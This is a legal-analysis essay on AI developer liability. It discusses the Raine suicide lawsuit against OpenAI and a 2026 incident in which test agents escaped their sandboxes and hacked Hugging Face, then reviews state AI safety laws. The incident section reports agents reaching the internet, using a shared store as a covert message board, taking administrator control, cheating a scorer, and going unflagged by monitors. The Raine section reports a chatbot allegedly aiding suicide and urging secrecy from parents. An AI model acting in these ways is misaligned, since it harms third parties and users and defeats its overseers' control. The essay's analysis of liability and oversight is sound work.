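Adam's parents claim that GPT-4o, the model he was using, led to his death through its humanlike manner and its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them (Fortune, 2025). They allege that over several months ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. Their lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

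They also allege that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. Raine (2025) told a Senate committee that the company had squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat a competing Google product to market. Another family's lawyers make the same allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and also allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team. The repetition proves little, because Raine cited press reports and the other lawyers may be relying on the same ones.

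OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company accused Adam of breaking its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted selectively from his chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

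The case has moved slowly since then. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put it and 11 other cases under one judge, although the Raines opposed this. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that by August Judge Ethan Schulman had approved lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that campaigning lawyers filed four more suits in October, which they expect to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that month, accusing it among other things of testing too little between releases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. As far as press reports show, no judge or jury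 has decided whether the Raines' central allegations are true.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The parents are suing for negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability in California covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

The main ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued another chatbot company after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with one of its characters and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She decided only whether the case could go ahead, however, and a California judge does not have to follow her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury reached a verdict.

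Whether ChatGPT is a product affects what each side has to prove. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI may therefore have to justify the features that the parents blame. For a negligence claim, the parents must prove that OpenAI was careless, but they don't have to show that ChatGPT is a product.

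Under *Anderson*, the California asbestos case, strict liability for failing to warn can require a manufacturer to know more than negligence does. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the law would not expect a reasonable developer to incorporate cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. OpenAI could therefore be strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk identified in new research that no developer had yet acted on, but still have a defence in negligence.

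### What "state-of-the-art testing" can prove

A developer accused of rushing its tests will want to reply that the tests were state of the art. OpenAI's public statement on the Raine case mentions safeguards and continuing work with clinicians, but does not describe the tests the company ran before releasing GPT-4o. Suppose OpenAI can prove that those tests were the best then available for mental health risks.

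That would help it in negligence, where using better methods than one's competitors is good evidence of care. But only a few companies build such models, and they write many of the tests. If none of them has tested how a model responds to a suicidal teenager over several months, a list of single questions may be the most advanced test in existence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand could point to radios that tugs could buy cheaply, whereas an AI company that has never written a suitable test can argue that none was available.

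Outside research weakens this argument. On the day the Raines sued, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide. The researchers had clinicians rate 30 questions by how risky they were to answer, then put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated riskiest, but they were inconsistent on those rated as medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that RAND found a need for "further refinement" in all three and wanted to set benchmarks.

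The study came out four months after Adam died, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew. But RAND used only techniques that were available in 2024 and did not need access to the models' internals. A court could reasonably conclude that developers might have run a similar study before release.

Even this test would have missed much of what the Raines allege, because it used isolated questions and their son talked to ChatGPT for months. A model can pass the best available test of single answers and still fail in a long conversation. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT had in some cases failed to block content it should have blocked, and that the company was looking at ways to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

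A jury would also want to know what the tests found. The asbestos companies paid for competent animal experiments at Saranac and kept quiet about the tumours. If a developer runs an excellent test, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway, the quality of the test makes the developer's legal position worse.

### What a jury would have to decide

The parents first have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the danger. It takes no research in computer science to foresee that some users will be suicidal, and that a chatbot designed to be agreeable may agree with them when it should not. ChatGPT's many referrals to crisis services also suggest that OpenAI expected such users. Nobody could have predicted the particular replies Adam received, but Choi thinks the precise manner of an injury is unimportant if its general nature was foreseeable. This is closer to the reasoning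 in *Hughes*, the case of the exploding lamp, than to that in *Doughty*.

Courts may still distinguish between kinds of victim. In April 2026 a federal judge let a related lawsuit continue. It concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after talking to ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as saying that whether the model encourages harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encourages self-harm. He was ruling on whether two lawsuits overlapped, not on fault, but under his distinction a company could foresee one of these harms without foreseeing the other.

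The parents can also rely on evidence of what OpenAI knew after it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The company ran the model on its own servers for the eleven months before Adam died, and the parents allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI had information about Adam in particular. It could reply that no employee read the messages, but a court may ask why a company that can detect a crisis automatically has nobody to respond to it.

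The allegation that testing lasted a single week does not settle whether more testing would have revealed the danger, because the choice of tests can matter more than the time spent on them. The parents need to identify a test that a reasonable developer would have run in 2024 and show what it would have found. One candidate is a test in which people, or another model, play a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages.

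Showing what a missing test would have revealed was the hardest step in the asbestos cases, but if OpenAI has kept a copy of GPT-4o, experts can still run the test. The match would be imperfect because the model varies its answers, OpenAI updated it several times, and ChatGPT could draw on memories of earlier chats. Still, if the old model encouraged the simulated teenager in 30 conversations out of 100, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that testing would have revealed nothing. The experts would have to use only methods that a developer could have thought of at the time.

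The jury must then consider whether a safeguard was available. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say that OpenAI could stop dangerous chats, as it already did with requests for copyrighted material. The comparison is imperfect because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a teenager in crisis. An amended complaint of October 2025 makes the stronger allegation that, shortly before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to keep talking. If that is true, a safeguard was available and OpenAI removed it. OpenAI might answer that ending a conversation can leave a suicidal person more alone. This is a serious point, but a developer should be able to support it with clinical evidence from before the change.

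OpenAI announced further protections after the lawsuit, including parental controls. California's rules of evidence do not let the parents use such improvements to prove negligence, because firms might otherwise hesitate to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court allowed this kind of evidence in strict liability claims, so whether the parents can use the new protections as evidence also depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product.

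Finally, the parents must connect the missing test or safeguard to the death. California law requires them to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, though there are exceptions, such as when the defendant's carelessness brought on the victim's state of mind. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether that exception applies. If he would probably have died anyway, OpenAI isn't liable in negligence, however badly it tested the model.

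OpenAI's arguments about misuse and the 100 referrals are weaker. A firm normally has to guard against misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI presumably banned requests for advice on self-harm because it expected some users to make them. The referrals support its claim to have had a working safeguard, but they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

### When nobody can predict the model

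The Raines can name precautions that OpenAI might have taken, but the law is less certain when a model does something harmful that nobody could have predicted and no known method would have prevented. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a negligence claim would then fail, because the developer took every reasonable precaution. Courts usually examine how carefully somebody carried out an activity, not whether they should have undertaken it. For example, they ask whether a driver was speeding, but seldom whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil therefore wants strict liability for the most advanced systems.

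In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, replying that releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be careless. On this view, the developer failed to take the precaution of withholding the model.

Under Hand's formula, releasing a model can be negligent even if the developer has taken every precaution short of withholding it. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million from a model, and customers will gain $30 million beyond what they pay. The model sometimes behaves dangerously for reasons that nobody understands, and the expected harm is $60 million. Withholding the model would sacrifice $50 million of benefits to avoid $60 million of harm, so releasing it is negligent.

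Now suppose the expected harm is $40 million. Under negligence, the company may release the model and owes nothing to the people it hurts. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay $40 million to earn $20 million, so it would withhold the model, even though the model's value to the public exceeds its harm by $10 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes account of such benefits to others, but in this example his preference leaves the victims to bear the harm. The example also depends on figures that no court would have.

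Two cases about drivers with epilepsy are a fair test of the disagreement, since nobody can predict when a seizure will start or prevent the crash once it does. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a man who knew he was subject to seizures had one at the wheel and killed four children. New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with criminal negligence for driving at all. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a driver had a seizure and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop in California. He took medication, his doctor knew that he drove, and he had not had a seizure for over ten years. The jury found that he had not been negligent, and the appeal court refused to hold him strictly liable.

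The first case supports Ramakrishnan, because going ahead despite a known tendency to dangerous behaviour can be careless even if nobody can say when the behaviour will occur. Choi also doubts that unpredictability does much to excuse a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls. But the second case supports Weil's complaint. Someone who had good reason to think the danger was under control will usually escape liability if it was not, and the shop's owners bore their own losses.

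A developer that has seen its model deceive its testers, and cannot explain why, resembles the first driver. One that has tested widely, released the model to a small group and found no problems is closer to the second. Neither case directly covers a developer that has barely looked for problems. A court would have to ask whether that developer had enough warning that it should have looked, just as the court might ask whether a driver who had blacked out at home should have seen a doctor.

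Weil's alternative also has precedents. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities mainly where reasonable care cannot remove the danger, which is the situation he describes. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway car because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. But courts also tend to exclude activities in common use. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases themselves say that over 700 million people a week used ChatGPT in August 2025, so a judge might hesitate to call it abnormal. Weil's argument is stronger for an experimental system that few people use and nobody can control.

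### Inferring carelessness from the failure

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law needs supplementing. He would let an injured person take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people may legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. Raine might qualify, since deliberately encouraging a suicide can be a crime in California.

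In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the California Supreme Court let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent. The court relied partly on evidence that the manufacturer's standard test for flaws in new bottles was almost infallible. If a good test exists, a dangerous bottle suggests that somebody was careless. AI developers have no such test, and even a careful developer's model may misbehave, so misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness than the exploding bottle was.

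The proposal would still be useful because developers hold most of the evidence about their own testing. A careful developer with a case to answer would have a reason to produce its records. The danger is that juries will find against every developer whose model does something dreadful. That would in effect be strict liability, much as Fujikura concluded about the Japanese pollution cases.

### Judging the people who build the system

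Choi focuses on the engineers. He thinks laws that concentrate on a system's features or computing power let its builders distance themselves from the harm it does. In a negligence case, a court would instead ask whether they took enough care in designing, testing and maintaining it. In Raine, the dispute over the week of testing would then matter more than what sort of thing a chatbot is.

The standard he describes is objective. A paid specialist cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and industry custom is not conclusive, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. But he points out that programmers have never agreed on what reasonable software development looks like, and quotes a federal framework's statement that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks. He therefore suggests that the law might treat AI developers more like doctors, whom American courts usually judge by the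 customs of their profession. Where a profession is divided, following the practice of a respectable minority is enough to meet the standard.

This would be fairer to an engineer who has to choose between two disputed methods. It is harder to justify as a standard for the largest companies. Medical customs come from many thousands of practitioners across many employers, while the customs of frontier AI come from a handful of competitors that may all be short of time before a launch. If each of them spent a week on safety tests, a week would be customary. Choi would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and requiring experts to describe the custom in open court would expose it. But this would not cover a good deal of inadequate testing that is common and not obviously unacceptable. *Helling*, the glaucoma case, is a better model for that.

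### Testing, delay and research

Negligence law can clearly require a developer to test its model for the kinds of harm it can already foresee. Simulating a few hundred conversations with suicidal users costs very little compared with training the model, and it might prevent deaths. The developer also has to keep monitoring the model after release, at least where it runs the model itself and can see what is going wrong.

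Negligence law can also require delay, but only if the extra time is likely to be useful. Suppose there is a one in fifty chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm, so the expected loss is $10 million. Two more months of testing would find the flaw, if it exists, four times out of five, and the developer could then repair it. The delay saves $8 million on average, so a developer that would lose only $5 million by waiting must wait. If the available tests would find the flaw only three times in ten, the delay saves $3 million on average, which is less than the developer would lose, and negligence law does not require it. The law can therefore require less testing when the available tests are worse, unless the risk is so large that the developer should not release the model at all.

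A court should be sceptical if a developer counts the sales it would lose to a competitor as part of the cost of waiting. If customers can get much the same service from Google, the public loses little by the delay, and most of the developer's lost revenue goes to another company.

Negligence law mostly cannot hold developers liable for failing to do new research. In the last example, the obvious solution is to invent better tests, but an injured person would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have done the research, that it would have succeeded in time, and that the result would have prevented the injury. Running an old model again can show what an omitted test would have found, but not what omitted research would have found. Ramakrishnan's argument avoids some of these problems, because a developer that cannot defend releasing a model with an unexplained risk has to explain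 the risk or withhold the model. But the argument depends on somebody already having evidence of the risk.

For some harms, the evidence now exists without further research. After the deaths alleged in these lawsuits, no developer can say it never imagined a chatbot encouraging a suicide. The October complaints against OpenAI also cite its own reports of agents committing computer crimes, so a developer whose model does the same next year will have had ample warning. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested such agents.

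The first occurrence of a new kind of harm is different. Ramakrishnan describes many frontier AI risks as novel and poorly understood, and says that society relies heavily on developers to discover them. He warns that the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from looking. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly before anyone is hurt.

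## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: one incident under each standard

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported. During a test of hacking ability, its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. If the incident had no precedent, OpenAI has the beginnings of a state of the art defence. But its agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, and some of its staff had noticed.

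### What happened

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software. Each agent was a copy of a model that could act on a computer by itself. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

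The agents could install programs from a shared internal store, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

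OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the rest.

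The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and did is therefore mostly the company's own account.

### What was known beforehand

| Date | Event or warning | Who knew before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | OpenAI publishes work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended | Public |
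| 12 May 2026 | An agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | Recorded in OpenAI's systems |
| Around 26 May | Agents get past the block on internet access, and an internal team sees this and some use of the message board | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and decide not to stop the run | OpenAI's on-call staff |
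| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI's security leaders, who did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after rebuilding the store and blocking the flaws it knew about | OpenAI |

OpenAI did not disclose the 2026 events until August. It described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It published the fuller chronology on 26 August.

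OpenAI also had a less obvious warning in its test results. Before the breach, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Other developers had similar trouble. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies by late July, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. How far these reports count against OpenAI depends on which appeared before the breach. Anthropic and Meta said only afterwards that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face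 breach* (2026).

### Why negligence is the main route

Product liability applies poorly to the breach. The research model was never for sale, the damage happened during a test, and the victim was a company, which cannot claim under the European Directive. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the copies in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' copies have. Negligence covers careless conduct at any stage, including testing, so it is the main route to compensation.

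Hugging Face would still have to overcome obstacles unrelated to what OpenAI knew. California courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so Hugging Face would have to show property damage or qualify for an exception. OpenAI could also point to flaws in Hugging Face's software, because California courts reduce damages when the victim was partly at fault. As far as press reports show, Hugging Face has not sued.

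Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents a developer facing a claim of this kind from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so OpenAI could claim that nobody could have known what its agents would do.

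### Industry custom

To show that it followed custom, OpenAI would need evidence of how other developers isolated their hacking tests in mid-2026 and how they responded to alarms. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that their containment was unreliable too. OpenAI's spokesman later called the problem "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

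This is a weak defence. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, and laboratories can foresee a danger that they have all identified.

Little is publicly known about what procedures developers had. The security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) think that which standards the industry should adopt is still an open question. It is also debatable which trade OpenAI should be compared with. OpenAI's technical report says that a fundamental of computer security is to give each user no more access than necessary, yet many of its research agents shared one login to the store. If a court compared OpenAI with companies that secure computer networks, it might find that OpenAI fell below custom.

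### The best existing methods

OpenAI already had better protection than it used in the test. It offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. When OpenAI tried this on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Unlike the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had failed to buy a device that others used, OpenAI had built its own protection and used it elsewhere.

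OpenAI responds that it was measuring what the models could do at their most dangerous, and that an agent instructed to behave may not show its full ability. That is a good reason to leave out the instructions, but it hardly applies to a monitor that only alerts staff, which does not make the agent less capable. Before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research tests.

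The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company revised and expanded the system after the attack, so this claim does not show what the version available in early July would have caught. The experiments behind the claim are also preliminary, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

OpenAI can fairly say that nobody knew about several of the software flaws the agents exploited. Whether that helps depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* had long expected capable models to pursue arbitrary goals deceptively and ruthlessly, but had not predicted the details. That general expectation would be enough under the reasoning in *Hughes*, the case of the exploding lamp. OpenAI could rely on *Doughty*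 to argue that hundreds of agents working together were a new and unexpected factor, at least until its staff saw the message board.

### What testing would have revealed

ExploitGym tested OpenAI's own product, so running it met part of a testing duty. The duty would also require OpenAI to test the sandbox, for example by letting a few closely watched agents try to escape before launching tens of thousands. Records of such trials would be the best evidence that the company met the duty. The technical report refers to earlier security testing but gives no results for this sandbox.

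In the asbestos cases, the injured workers struggled to prove what a missing test would have shown, but here the results already existed. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June staff knew that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the store. The tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI could have waited until somebody explained how the agents had got that far, which would have delayed an evaluation by perhaps a few weeks. Under Hand's formula, that burden is small compared with the chance that many persistent hacking agents would reach other people's computers, especially since they had already reached the internet once.

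The company's best reply is that the leaders who handled the July incident did not appreciate what a team had seen in May. English judges accepted a similar argument in Quantum's case, where the risk manager knew things about noise that people at the company's factories had not considered. The argument would be weaker in California, because American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. A careful company also makes sure that warnings reach someone who understands them.

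Causation is less clear. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because rebuilding the store wiped the message board and the agents then found other flaws. Resuming on 7 July was a more direct cause.

The missed warning in May may matter most. The research model was still in training while its agents had access to the message board, and OpenAI found that some of them had earned rewards for cheating. Nobody has published evidence of how the model would have behaved if OpenAI had corrected this in May. The company also hasn't said why its staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue, or whether the team that saw the message board in May reported it to anyone senior. It says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

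### New research

A research duty would have required OpenAI to find out why agents behave like this. Its investigators later concluded that the agents probably learned to invent communication channels because the company had trained them to collaborate through official ones. They also found that agents took greater risks the longer they worked on tasks they could not solve. Both findings are useful to every developer.

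Anyone claiming that OpenAI breached such a duty would have to prove that it could have finished the studies by July and that the results would have changed how it ran the test. OpenAI says many of its new training methods were in development well before the breach, but that does not establish when they would have been ready.

The breach is a poor argument for a research duty, because OpenAI could probably have prevented it without new science. On 20 July its staff stopped the test and blocked research agents' access to outside networks, using tools they already had.

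### Lawsuits and inquiries

Officials first sought to secure the evidence. In early August, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and California's announced one on 1 October.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers access "knowingly and without permission", so constructive knowledge is a doubtful basis for the claim. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving without knowing that they were inside another company's servers,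 which it says it realised only on 20 July.

LASST must also show that it was harmed. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST claims to have diverted resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Grande (2026), *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* adds that the complaint weighs the possible public harm from such tests against the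 technology's benefits, a comparison that resembles Hand's. A few days earlier, the campaign group Public Citizen and others had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further development.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

### What developers are now taken to know

Since the summer of 2026, developers have been in the position of an employer that has heard about the experiments in Doughty's case. They should know that agents may cheat when a task looks impossible, that agents in separate sandboxes may find each other through a shared service, and that blocking their direct internet access does not isolate them. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. This knowledge will then count against anyone who tests those models carelessly.

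OpenAI's later conduct also shows what precautions are possible. It stopped all work with the research model on 25 July, delayed other training and began monitoring agents' reasoning during tests. Under its new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. As in the Raine case, a claimant can't use these later improvements to prove that OpenAI was negligent. But that rule doesn't protect a competitor that has read about the improvements and still fails to respond to an alarm.

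OpenAI may be the first company judged by the higher expectation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If that is true, the company can hardly say it did not foresee an escape, and it seems to have missed its own 30-minute target.

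California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had published only 27. If the figures are right, competitors could have learned from only about a third of them. Like the tumour findings at Saranac, the rest were unpublished, so they are evidence of what OpenAI knew, but a careful competitor could not have read about them.

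## State laws, company promises and proposed spending quotas for AI safety research

California alleges that OpenAI published only a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Even if that is true, the company may not have had to report most of the rest. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mostly limits the term to events that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage. An incident that hurts nobody counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public can't demand to see the reports, and the Office will publish only anonymised,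 aggregated information once a year, so competitors may learn little from them.

### What three states require

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

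New York and Illinois have adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Disclosure | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Much the same | Much the same |
| Industry consensus | Developer describes how it incorporates consensus best practices | Much the same | Much the same |
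| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| New safety research | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York nearly went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. This was close to a negligence standard that the state could enforce before anyone was hurt. The legislature then repealed this text and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The amended Act's stated aim, according to the New York State Senate's copy, is "to create more transparency".

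New York kept a power that California lacks. A new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which may help the law keep up with the science. But an agency can normally make rules only to carry out duties in its statute, and the coke-oven ruling suggests that American judges will not let an agency order research unless the statute clearly authorizes it.

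Illinois added an audit requirement, which California's legislators had considered for SB 53 but dropped, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's analysis lists what an Illinois auditor must report, including whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the state of its internal controls. The Illinois attorney general can read the whole report, and the public gets a summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties under the Illinois law as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

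The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what its framework promised, and does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer with a modest framework may therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

### What SB 53 means by best practice

The first of the ten subjects is the closest SB 53 comes to a knowledge standard. A large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Strictly, the developer only has to describe its approach, so it would apparently comply if it explained why it had adopted two international standards and rejected a third. It might not comply if it ignored all such standards and practices, because "incorporating" assumes that it adopts something. SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework,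 so whatever it writes there becomes binding.

The word "consensus" sets a low requirement. Suppose a university publishes a much better test for whether a model will sabotage its supervisors, and no developer uses it. A signatory of the European Code, which refers to the forefront of research, would have to take that test into account, but a developer in California would not have to mention it. A national or international standard could be stricter than industry practice, but the bodies that write such standards usually work by consensus too. SB 53 is even weaker on the reports that accompany new models, where developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

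None of this sets the standard of care in a negligence claim. The legislature recorded that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. An injured person can therefore still argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry's consensus was inadequate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the law is hard to update. State officials must recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of the models and companies covered. The group wants agencies to set binding standards and suggests they could draw on industry best practices. If agencies relied only on those practices, they would just turn the existing consensus into law.

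### Who checks, and what a certificate is worth

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who check AI systems. Under the first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying methods for assessing them. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

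The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors more generally. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. They can't assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist.

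Neither law creates a certificate that a model is safe. A registered auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law's rules. The audit report must also list any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose what the auditor could not examine. Both laws require the state to announce that it is not endorsing anyone.

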